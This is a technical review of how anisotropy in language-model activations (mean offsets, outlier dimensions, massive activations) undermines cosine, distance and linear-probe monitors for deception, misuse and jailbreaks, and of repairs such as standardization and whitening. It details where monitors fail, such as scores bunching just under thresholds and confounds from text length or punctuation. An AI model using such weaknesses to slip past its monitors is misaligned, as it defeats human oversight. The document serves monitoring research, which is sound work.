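# How Representation Anisotropy Undermines Similarity-Based Activation Monitors

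## How monitors read activations, and what anisotropy is

An activation monitor scores a language model's internal vectors, called activations, to flag a property such as deception, misuse or factual error. Most monitors use the angle between two vectors, the distance between them, or a weighted sum of one vector's coordinates. Anisotropy means that the vectors are spread unevenly across directions. It matters for monitoring because two activations can have a small angle between them, or be far apart, for reasons unrelated to the property being monitored.

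### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of d numbers, with d usually in the thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from the vectors of that token and the tokens before it, and adds the update to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the token's activation (or hidden state) at that layer.

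A text of 500 tokens passing through 40 layers produces 20,000 such vectors, so a monitor's designer has to choose which to use. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the final token's vector at one layer to judge whether a text complies with a written rule. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) averages the vectors over all the tokens of a prompt. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) scores every token as the model processes it.

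One reason to monitor activations is that hidden states carry information missing from the output. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live models, cites earlier work in which simple classifiers on activations recovered whether a model treats a statement as true and detected backdoored models from a single direction in the residual stream. The other reason is cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second language model read every conversation could double serving costs. A probe adds only the cost of a small classifier, because the monitored model has already computed its activations. Their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind runs on Gemini.

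Text monitors are no longer clearly more accurate either. Alfano and colleagues trained a small recurrent probe that caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agent sessions, while a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Both were calibrated to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes for sabotage beat every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, but that false positives may hamper realistic deployment.

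### What the monitors compute

Write a for the activation under test. A cosine monitor compares it with a reference vector r, which may be one stored example or the average of a class:

cos(a, r) = a·r / (‖a‖ ‖r‖)

The result runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the lengths of both vectors.

A distance monitor keeps a bank of stored activations r₁, r₂, … and computes the distance ‖a − rⱼ‖ to each, then uses the smallest distance, the average over the k nearest, or the labels of those neighbours. A recent example is MTK, which detects jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what it would otherwise refuse. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes MTK as storing 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts and counting, at each layer, how many malicious ones rank ahead of the nearest benign ones. Once all vectors are scaled to length 1, distance and cosine rank neighbours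 in the same order, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v).

A linear probe computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold τ:

s = w·a + b, with an alarm when s > τ

The weights w can come from logistic regression or, with less computation, from the average activation of one class minus the average of the other. Sadhu and colleagues build such a mean-difference probe from ten labelled pairs. They note that the probe's score equals the activation's length times its cosine with w, so length could distort the score, but in their tests the raw score and the cosine alone performed similarly. The Fisher direction, discussed in a later section, adjusts the mean difference for the covariance of the data.

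### The two forms of anisotropy

Three statistical terms describe a cloud of activations. The mean μ is the average vector. The covariance matrix Σ describes how the coordinates vary together. Its diagonal contains the variance of each coordinate, its off-diagonal entries are the covariances, and its trace, tr Σ, is the total variance. The principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by the variance of the data along each one. They are the eigenvectors of Σ, and their eigenvalues are those variances.

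A cloud can be anisotropic because μ lies far from the origin, so that every activation shares a large common component, or because a few principal components hold most of the variance. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found both in word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. The mean's length was between one sixth and one half of the average length of a word vector, and after they subtracted the mean, about 10 of the 300 directions still dominated. These directions largely encoded how frequent a word is. Removing the mean and those few directions raised agreement with human similarity judgements by 2.3% on average, which suggests that frequency had been obscuring meaning in the cosine scores.

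The literature uses "anisotropy" inconsistently. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured it both by the average cosine between randomly chosen words and by the share of variance in the first principal component. Many later papers report only the average cosine. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that isotropy is a property of the covariance, because subtracting the mean makes the average cosine indicate perfect isotropy without changing how the variance is distributed. For monitoring, it is best to distinguish a mean offset from uneven variance, since they degrade different scores and need different fixes.

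### What a mean offset does

Suppose x and y are activations of two unrelated inputs, so that each equals μ plus its own independent deviation. The expected dot product is ‖μ‖², because the deviations average out. The expected squared length of each vector is ‖μ‖² + tr Σ. Dividing one by the other gives

E[cos(x, y)] ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ)

*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) derives this approximation for the case where all coordinates have equal variance. It requires that activation norms not vary much, and it can fail badly when a few tokens have massive activations, which are extremely large values in fixed coordinates.

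If activations have 1,000 coordinates, each with variance 1, and one coordinate has a mean of 100 while the others have a mean of 0, then ‖μ‖² = 10,000 and tr Σ = 1,000. Two unrelated inputs have an expected cosine of 10,000/11,000, or about 0.91. Without the offset of 100, their cosine would centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, by the large-d result in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024). A cosine of 0.9 is therefore slightly below average for unrelated inputs with the offset, but would be almost thirty standard deviations above average without it.

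The differences between activations now have to fit into the remaining range. If the deviations of two activations have cosine c, the full cosine is roughly 0.91 + 0.09c. This compression mostly preserves the order of the scores, so a cutoff tuned on one model and layer can still work there, but it is meaningless for other models or layers. The order can still change, because an activation with unusually large deviations will score lower against every reference, whatever its content. Splitting the cosine into a sum of per-coordinate terms, as *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) does, shows that a single coordinate supplies nearly all of the 0.91. Real models have such outlier dimensions, which the next section covers.

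Offsets of this size do occur. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measured the cosine between the hidden states of unrelated questions and found averages above 0.90 in several Qwen models. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found raised average cosines in nearly all the text, speech and image transformers they examined. In some of these models, the average cosine did not track the length of the mean vector across layers, so Godey et al. conclude that a shared drift does not fully explain the raised cosines. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because by the formula above the cosine depends on the mean's length relative to the total variance, not on its length alone.

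Averaging over tokens makes the problem worse. Averaging n independent deviations reduces their variance to tr Σ/n but leaves μ the same size, so longer texts move closer to the shared mean and to each other. Mitra and Kumar simulated vectors with 4,096 coordinates, unit variance and a mean of length 10. Under their formula, the expected cosine is 0.02 between two single tokens and 0.71 between two averages over 100 tokens. In four code models, relative text length alone explained 52–75% of the variation in how similar other programming languages appeared to Python. A monitor that applies cosine to averaged activations may therefore be measuring text length.

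Distance and linear scores are far less exposed. In x − y the common mean cancels exactly, and in a linear probe it adds the constant w·μ to every score, which the threshold can absorb. (A distance monitor that first scales its vectors to unit length inherits the weakness of cosine.)

### What uneven variance does

If the dominant coordinate in the example instead has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, the average cosine of unrelated inputs drops to 0, because the coordinate is as often negative as positive. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) states more generally that zero-mean data have an average cosine of 0, whatever the shape of the cloud. But individual cosines are now useless, and an engineer who checked only the average would miss this. Two activations at a typical distance from zero on that coordinate, about 67, have a cosine near +0.82 if their signs agree and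 near −0.82 if they differ, and how well the other 999 coordinates match hardly changes it.

The same coordinate also supplies about 91% of the expected squared distance between two activations, so an activation's nearest neighbours are mostly those that happen to match it on that coordinate. The effect on a linear probe depends on its weight vector w. A dominant component can swamp the probe's score if it overlaps with w, but adds no noise if it is orthogonal to w. A single anisotropy score for a layer is therefore a poor guide to how anisotropy affects a given probe. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) shows that a refined version of IsoScore assigns the same value to any two covariance matrices with the same eigenvalues, regardless of which directions carry the variance.

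### Centering, standardization and whitening

The standard corrections differ in how much of μ and Σ they use.

| Correction | Formula | Quantities to estimate when d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Centering | x − μ | 4,096 |
| Standardization | (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ for each coordinate i | 8,192 |
| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ) | about 8.4 million |

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i. Centering removes a mean offset but leaves the variance unchanged. Standardization also gives every coordinate a variance of 1, which is enough when the excess variance is confined to individual coordinates. Whitening turns the covariance matrix into the identity, so it also handles dominant directions that span many coordinates. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which concerns tests of social bias in word vectors, recommends whitening before any use of cosine, on the grounds that cosine reliably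 measures association only when Σ is close to a multiple of the identity.

An example with two coordinates shows how standardization differs from whitening. Suppose both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Standardization changes nothing, since it subtracts 0 and divides by 1. The data still form a thin ellipse, with a variance of 1.99 along the diagonal where the coordinates rise together and 0.01 across it. Before whitening, the point (1, 1) is more than three times as far from the mean as (0.3, −0.3). Whitening divides by the standard deviation in each direction, 1.41 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it, which puts (1, 1) at a distance of 1.0 and (0.3, −0.3) at 4.2. If the monitored property appears as a disagreement between two coordinates that normally move together, whitening makes it easier to detect, but standardization does not.

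But whitening magnifies everything in the low-variance directions, in this case tenfold, including errors in the estimate of Σ. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, the sample covariance has zero eigenvalues and cannot be inverted. Practitioners then use shrinkage, which pulls the estimate toward a simpler matrix before inverting it.

### Ranking and thresholds

AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful input a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks inputs and doesn't depend on a threshold. Once an operator sets a threshold, the monitor also has a false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that trigger an alarm, and a detection rate, the share of harmful inputs that do.

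The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a score is the gap between its two class means divided by its standard deviation within a class. If the scores of both classes are Gaussian with the same standard deviation s, the difference between a random positive and a random negative score is also Gaussian, with mean SNR·s and standard deviation √2·s. The probability that this difference exceeds zero is

AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2)

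where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Under the same assumption, a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate sits 1.645 standard deviations above the harmless mean and detects a share Φ(SNR − 1.645) of the harmful inputs.

| SNR | AUROC | Detection at 5% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% |
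| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% |

The SNR also shows how uneven variance affects a probe. Suppose a property raises each of two uncorrelated coordinates by 1, and their standard deviations are 1 and 10. A mean-difference probe weights both equally, so its class gap is 2 and its noise is √101, for an SNR of 0.2 and an AUROC of 0.56. After standardization, the noisy coordinate gets a tenth of the weight, the SNR rises to about 1.0, and the AUROC rises to 0.76. Centering alone would leave the AUROC at 0.56 because it shifts every score by the same amount.

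Real scores often don't follow Gaussian distributions. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on Llama-2 against a family of jailbreaks that append an optimized suffix. The AUROC was 0.942, for which the Gaussian formulas predict about 72% detection at a 5% false-positive rate, but measured detection was 11.4% at a 5.4% false-positive rate. The attack scores were bunched just under the threshold, so allowing a false-positive rate of 7.6% raised detection to 100%.

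A threshold can also fail because the harmless traffic changes. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. Across four models, MTK flagged 11.6–27.2% of harmless prompts, and a linear probe flagged 12.4–19.8%. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports 27–31% for mean-difference probes with a nominal 5% threshold set on the wrong kind of harmless prompt. If the mean activation of the new traffic differs from the old by a vector δ, every probe score moves by w·δ, and an upward shift of one standard deviation is enough to raise a 5% false-positive rate to 26%. If harmful inputs shift by the same amount, the AUROC does not change.

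None of this proves that anisotropy caused those failures. Tehabsim and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for MTK and the linear probe. The reference data for both included prompts from the same curated collection, so that collection received unusually low scores, which lowered the threshold. Not every monitor exceeds its intended false-alarm rate by much, either. The probe of Alfano and colleagues, set to flag 5% of benign validation sessions, flagged 5.44% of benign test sessions and only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. The choice of threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare and a monitor that interrupts many harmless users is of little use.

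## Outlier dimensions in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet

Much of what researchers know about outlier dimensions comes from BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, four language models from 2018 and 2019. Their base versions have 12 layers and represent each token with 768 coordinates. GPT-2 predicts the next token, BERT and RoBERTa predict masked ones, and XLNet predicts tokens in shuffled order. Researchers studied these models to compare the meanings of words and sentences rather than to monitor a model, but they used the same cosine scores as a cosine monitor.

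### Random words with a cosine near 1

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Kawin Ethayarajh tested how much a word's vector changes from one sentence to another. Ethayarajh computed the average cosine between the vectors of the same word in different sentences for each layer of BERT, GPT-2 and an older network called ELMo. That average means little without a baseline, so Ethayarajh also computed the average cosine between randomly chosen words in each layer.

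The baseline was far from zero. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also had higher baselines in their upper layers, with some exceptions. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone and subtracted the baseline from every similarity score.

### One coordinate out of 768

Two years later, William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that the cone mostly lies along a few coordinate axes. They ran random Wikipedia articles through all four models and drew 500,000 pairs of tokens. To the cosine of a pair u, v, coordinate i contributes

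uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Averaging this term over all pairs gives the coordinate's share of the expected cosine. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the expected cosine. In two older word-vector models, no coordinate accounted for more than 11%.

XLNet's dominant coordinate had an average value of 180 in the final layer, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine similarity, that average stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model. Removing them also changed some earlier conclusions. In GPT-2's upper layers, two uses of the same word looked no more alike than two random words in the full space, but they were clearly more alike without those five coordinates.

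XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, has the same defect. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* that one coordinate contributed 0.77 of the average cosine similarity of 0.92 between random sentences.

### Why some outliers change rankings and others do not

A large average cosine is not necessarily harmful. Suppose an activation q has two candidate matches, a and b. Without one of their coordinates, all three vectors have length 1, and q has a cosine of 0.5 with a and 0.1 with b. If the excluded coordinate equals 3 in every vector, the full cosines are 9.5/10 = 0.95 and 9.1/10 = 0.91, so a is still the better match. If that coordinate is instead 3 in q, 1 in a and 5 in b, the cosines become 0.78 and 0.94, and b becomes the better match even though the other coordinates haven't changed.

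Timkey and van Schijndel therefore ran a second test. They removed the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosine of every pair, and correlated the new values with the old. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates account for.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | r² without the top coordinate | r² without the top three |
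|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 8 | 0.461 | 37.6% | 0.894 | 0.797 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, one coordinate out of 768 determined almost entirely which pairs looked similar. (The published values for removing three and five coordinates are identical in every transformer layer, so one set is probably a copying error. The values for a single coordinate are unaffected.)

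The average cosine is a poor measure of this damage. It was about the same in GPT-2's layer 8 as in BERT's layer 11, but similarities computed without the top coordinate explained 89% of the variation in the original similarities in GPT-2 and 5% in BERT. Subtracting a baseline, as Ethayarajh did, makes scores from different layers easier to compare but cannot restore a ranking.

Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated the test with Euclidean distance, which a constant offset does not affect, this time removing the coordinates with the most variance. In BERT's final layer, removing one coordinate left r² at 0.990, compared with 0.213 for cosine. In GPT-2's layer 9, removing three coordinates reduced r² to 0.002. Replacing cosine with Euclidean distance would thus solve the problem in one model and make it worse in another.

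The dominant coordinates mostly responded to superficial features, especially full stops and the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. A monitor that compares a full stop's activation with stored examples from other kinds of token may therefore be detecting punctuation.

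### Whether the model uses these coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether models rely mainly on their outlier dimensions. If they did, a cosine score that reflected only those dimensions would still describe the model's behaviour. The test set one dimension at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominate cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Outlier dimensions often mattered more than ordinary ones, but not nearly in proportion to their share of the cosine.

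Other work assigns outlier dimensions a larger role. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few of them (less than 0.0001% of the parameters) significantly disrupts six models of the BERT family. The effect varied in four other models, including GPT-2 and XLNet. This is compatible with Timkey and van Schijndel's result, because they zeroed a coordinate in one late layer at a time, whereas *BERT Busters* attributes the disruption to large weights in the same dimension throughout the network. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that outlier dimensions in the last layer of many newer models raise the probability of frequent words, and that the other dimensions can outweigh them when a rarer word fits.

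Outlier dimensions can also hold the information a classifier needs. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no language tasks, then classified each sentence by a threshold on only the coordinate with the highest variance. With this method, GPT-2 classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91.69% accuracy, against 91.77% for the full model. Averaged over the five tasks, the relative loss in accuracy was 2.85% for GPT-2, 16.33% for BERT and 19.23% for RoBERTa. Even in BERT, another outlier dimension nearly matched the full model on one task.

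This is weak evidence about a monitor on a model that wasn't trained on the monitored property, because fine-tuning may have moved the answer into those coordinates. It is still a reason not to delete outlier dimensions by default, since deletion loses whatever they encode. Standardization keeps them at a smaller scale.

### Repairs for cosine similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four corrections by how well their similarity scores matched human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardization worked best, improving on the raw cosine everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centering alone helped most models, but not the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates have exceptionally high variance, which centering does not change. After standardization, the last layers matched the human ratings about as well as the middle ones. The last layers therefore retain word meaning.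 Earlier researchers thought it was lost there because the outlier dimensions obscured it.

The third repair was Mu and Viswanath's removal of the mean and the top D principal components:

v′ = (v − μ) − Σⱼ₌₁ᴰ (uⱼ·v) uⱼ

Here u₁, u₂, … are the principal components, and Mu and Viswanath recommend setting D to about 1% of the number of coordinates. In practice, D is hard to choose. With seven components removed, the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still agreed poorly with human ratings. Removing only one component worked better for RoBERTa, but no choice of D helped GPT-2 much.

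The fourth repair replaces each value with its rank among the vector's coordinates, then correlates the ranks of the two vectors. A coordinate with a value of 180 gets the highest rank, as it would with a value of 5. This method doesn't require estimating a mean or covariance from a reference corpus. It improved agreement in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization did.

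Rank correlation outperforms cosine only on some encoders. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. On the nine encoders where one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, ranks beat cosine by 0.053 in correlation with the human labels. On the other ten, they gained nothing. The advantage of the best alternative measure had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest coordinate (0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case), but only 0.69 with the average cosine of random pairs. For example, random pairs in E5-large have an average cosine of 0.70, but no coordinate holds more than 0.2% of the variance, and cosine works well.

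Parupudi then removed the top ten principal components. On the nine anisotropic encoders, cosine improved, and the best alternative measure's advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only about 10%, so the gain does not come from having fewer dimensions. On the ten well-spread encoders, removing the top components made cosine slightly worse because the leading directions in those encoders carry meaning.

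Whitening is the most thorough repair. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) applied it to sentence vectors from BERT, and *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* applied a variant to seven models, estimating the covariance from up to 100,000 sampled vectors per model. Whitening variants differ only by a rotation, which leaves every cosine unchanged, so the choice of variant doesn't affect a cosine monitor. The table gives the correlation of similarity scores with human labels before and after each repair.

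| Repair | Tested on | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 components removed | GloVe word vectors, rare words | 0.464 | 0.520 | Mu and Viswanath |
| Top 10 components removed | 9 anisotropic encoders | 0.324 | 0.417 | Parupudi |
| Top 10 components removed | 10 well-spread encoders | 0.602 | 0.588 | Parupudi |
| Rank correlation | 9 anisotropic encoders | 0.324 | 0.377 | Parupudi |
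| Whitening | GPT-2, word pairs | 0.263 | 0.620 | *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* |
| Whitening | BERT, word pairs | 0.560 | 0.658 | *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* |
| Whitening | BERT, sentence pairs | 0.633 | 0.578 | *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* |

The rows use different datasets, so they can't be used to rank the repairs, but they do show that representations with the worst geometry gain the most. Hämmerl and colleagues likewise found that zeroing outliers or whitening helped raw multilingual models but did little or nothing for a model already fine-tuned to compare sentences.

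Better agreement with human ratings is also a limited test of a repair. In *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025) gave each token a random vector, and after post-processing these vectors came close to BERT on sentence similarity. Much of the score on that benchmark apparently comes from counting shared words, so a high score is weak evidence that a repair would help a monitor detect deception.

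### How whitening changes tests of social bias

Word-association tests are closer to monitoring, because they use cosine to reach a verdict. A test takes two sets of target words, such as musical instruments and weapons, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. For each target word w it computes s(w), the average cosine with the pleasant words minus the average cosine with the unpleasant words. The effect size is

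d = (mean s of instruments − mean s of weapons) / standard deviation of s

Randomly reassigning the target words to the two sets shows whether d is statistically significant. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* reports ten such tests on each of seven models. Whitening changed the result of 22 of the 70 tests, with 12 associations losing significance and 10 gaining it.

| Model | Average cosine before whitening | Verdicts changed | Effect sizes that moved by more than 0.5 |
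|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

RoBERTa's result looks puzzling because its average cosine is nearly as high as GPT-2's. The formula for d partly explains this. Adding a constant to every cosine leaves s(w) unchanged, and shrinking every cosine by the same factor leaves d unchanged because the factor cancels in the division. A mean offset that only compresses the scores therefore cannot change a verdict, even if it pushes them very close to 1. The verdict changes only when a correction affects some words more than others. Counting verdicts also understates how much RoBERTa changed, because several of its effect sizes moved substantially without crossing the significance threshold.

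It is harder to tell whether the new verdicts are more accurate. For instruments and weapons, GPT-2's effect size went from −0.87 to 1.05. The first value implies that GPT-2 associates weapons with pleasantness more than it does instruments, which contradicts one of the most reliable findings about human associations, so whitening probably corrected an error. But all three race tests on BERT and two of the three on GPT-2 lost statistical significance, and there is no evidence beyond the embedding geometry to show which result is right. Developers of a monitor have an easier task because they can check both versions against labelled examples.

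### When whitening harms a classifier

Whitening often lowers the accuracy of classifiers trained on labelled examples. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers on sentence vectors from eight models, with and without whitening. Whitening reduced accuracy in 55 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. Average accuracy over seven datasets fell from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA, whose vectors have 4,096.

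If the covariance is invertible, whitening loses no information. Any weighted sum of the original coordinates equals some weighted sum of the whitened ones, so the same linear classifiers remain available. The harm must then come from estimation and training, because with few examples, the low-variance directions that whitening magnifies are mostly noise. Consistent with this, LLaMA's largest loss, from 90.4% to 60.8%, came on a dataset of 3,777 customer reviews, fewer than the number of coordinates in its representations.

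Whitening has a second problem that even unlimited data would not fix. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) shows that making a space isotropic conflicts with keeping its classes in separate clusters. Suppose two equally common classes lie 4 units apart along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each class. The total variance along that direction is 1 + 2² = 5, so whitening divides it by √5 and reduces the gap to 1.8. An uninformative direction with a variance of 1 keeps its scale. A cosine or distance monitor then gives less weight to the direction that separates the classes, because the separation itself adds to the variance. Whitening helps such a monitor when the high variance comes from irrelevant features, but hurts it when the variance comes from the monitored property.

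### Outlier dimensions in newer models

Some of the four older models are extreme cases. In GPT-2, one coordinate holds 41% of the variance by Parupudi's measurements, compared with 15% in Qwen2.5-7B and 3% in Mistral-7B. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across a range of models, the largest coordinate holds about 9% of the variance on average (from 1% to 17% in individual models), and the top five coordinates together hold about 19%.

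Smaller outliers still affect similarity scores. The best alternative measure beat cosine similarity by 0.067 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.057 on RoBERTa. For Qwen, Parupudi represented each text by the activation of its last token, as many monitors do.

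## Massive activations in large language models

The outlier dimensions of BERT and GPT-2 have an unusual mean or variance across many tokens. Larger and newer models also produce massive activations, which are extreme values that appear at only one or a few tokens of a text, always in the same few coordinates. A monitor that averages over a whole text usually includes at least one massive activation, while one that reads a single ordinary token may never include any.

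### A few tokens and a few coordinates

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of these extreme values. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. Some massive activations were 100,000 times larger than other activations, and their values stayed largely the same whatever the input.

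Simple statistics can make a massive activation look like an outlier dimension. Suppose a coordinate equals 5,000 at one token in 100, and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the rest. Over all tokens, its mean is 50 and its standard deviation is about 500. Standardizing with these figures shrinks the ordinary variation from 1 to 0.002, so the coordinate has almost no influence on comparisons between the other 99 tokens. Estimating means and variances after removing the extreme tokens is safer.

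### How large they get

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports maximum activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30–40 in Llama-3-8B, and only in its final layers. The Llama figure probably understates the model's maximum, because activations were collected only at the words being studied. Llama 3 places a special marker before every text, and a massive activation would be most likely at that marker. Qwen2.5 adds no marker, so the first token can be one of the studied words. The Llama measurements still show that the model's ordinary words have no extreme values.

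Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 models from eight families and recorded activations at every token. They also applied Sun and colleagues' criterion, under which a value is massive if it exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same token's vector.

| Model | Largest absolute activation | Meets the criterion |
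|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | No |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | Yes |
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 | Yes |

Twenty of the 24 models met the criterion. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed because its maximum activation, 7,968, was only about 570 times the median of 13.9 in the same token. A value that large distorts an average just as much whether or not it meets the criterion, so a monitor's designer should look at the maximum itself.

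The size of the largest activation depended more on model family than on parameter count. Within most families it grew with the number of parameters, but Qwen3-32B's maximum was 23 times that of the similarly sized Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest activation was in the residual stream, where most monitors read.

### How they arise and what they do

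Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the process in Qwen3-4B. Each layer contains an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, and normalizes the token's vector before each of them. The normalization, called RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square value and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

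In the first layers, the first token's activations are about as large as those of other tokens. At layer 7, its vector lines up with the coordinates that have the largest weights, so its normalized vector is much larger than the others. The feed-forward network then amplifies this vector to values several hundred times larger than in the previous layer. The layer adds the result to the residual stream, where it persists because later layers add only comparatively small updates. From then on, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every input.

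Shi and colleagues report a single layer of this kind in models of several sizes and families. Chen and colleagues find more variation between models. In Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, the maximum jumps in the early or middle layers and then stays high, but in Qwen3.5 and Gemma it grows gradually with depth.

The next step involves attention. An attention head assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, then outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens, called values. The weights must sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. In practice, much of the weight goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In Qwen3-4B, attention sinks appear in the layer immediately after the massive activation. If p₀ is the weight on the first token and v₀ is its value, the head's output is

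p₀v₀ + p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ

The first token's vector hardly depends on the input, so its value vector v₀ is nearly constant. An attention head that puts most of its weight on the first token therefore adds almost the same vector every time, which is why Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as bias terms.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes experiments in which setting massive activations to zero severely damaged a model, but replacing them with their average over many inputs did no significant harm. The model therefore depends on these values, although they carry almost no information about the particular text. A monitor can discard them from its own copy of the activations with little loss, as long as the model's copy stays intact.

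### Disputed causes

An older theory is that rare tokens cause anisotropy because the loss function keeps pushing their vectors in a common direction during training, which gives all vectors a shared offset. Godey and colleagues tested this on models that read characters or bytes, which rare tokens should affect much less. These models were also anisotropic, in some cases more so than ordinary ones.

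Godey and colleagues then looked for a cause in self-attention. In an untrained BERT layer, the outputs were slightly more similar to each other than the inputs were, and adding a shared offset to the inputs concentrated attention on fewer tokens. An attention weight depends on the dot product of one token's query vector and another token's key vector. When they followed one BERT model through training, the average query and average key drifted in parallel or opposite directions while the dot products grew larger and attention became sharper. They argue from these results that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention. The training evidence shows that drift and sharp attention develop together, but not that one causes the other.

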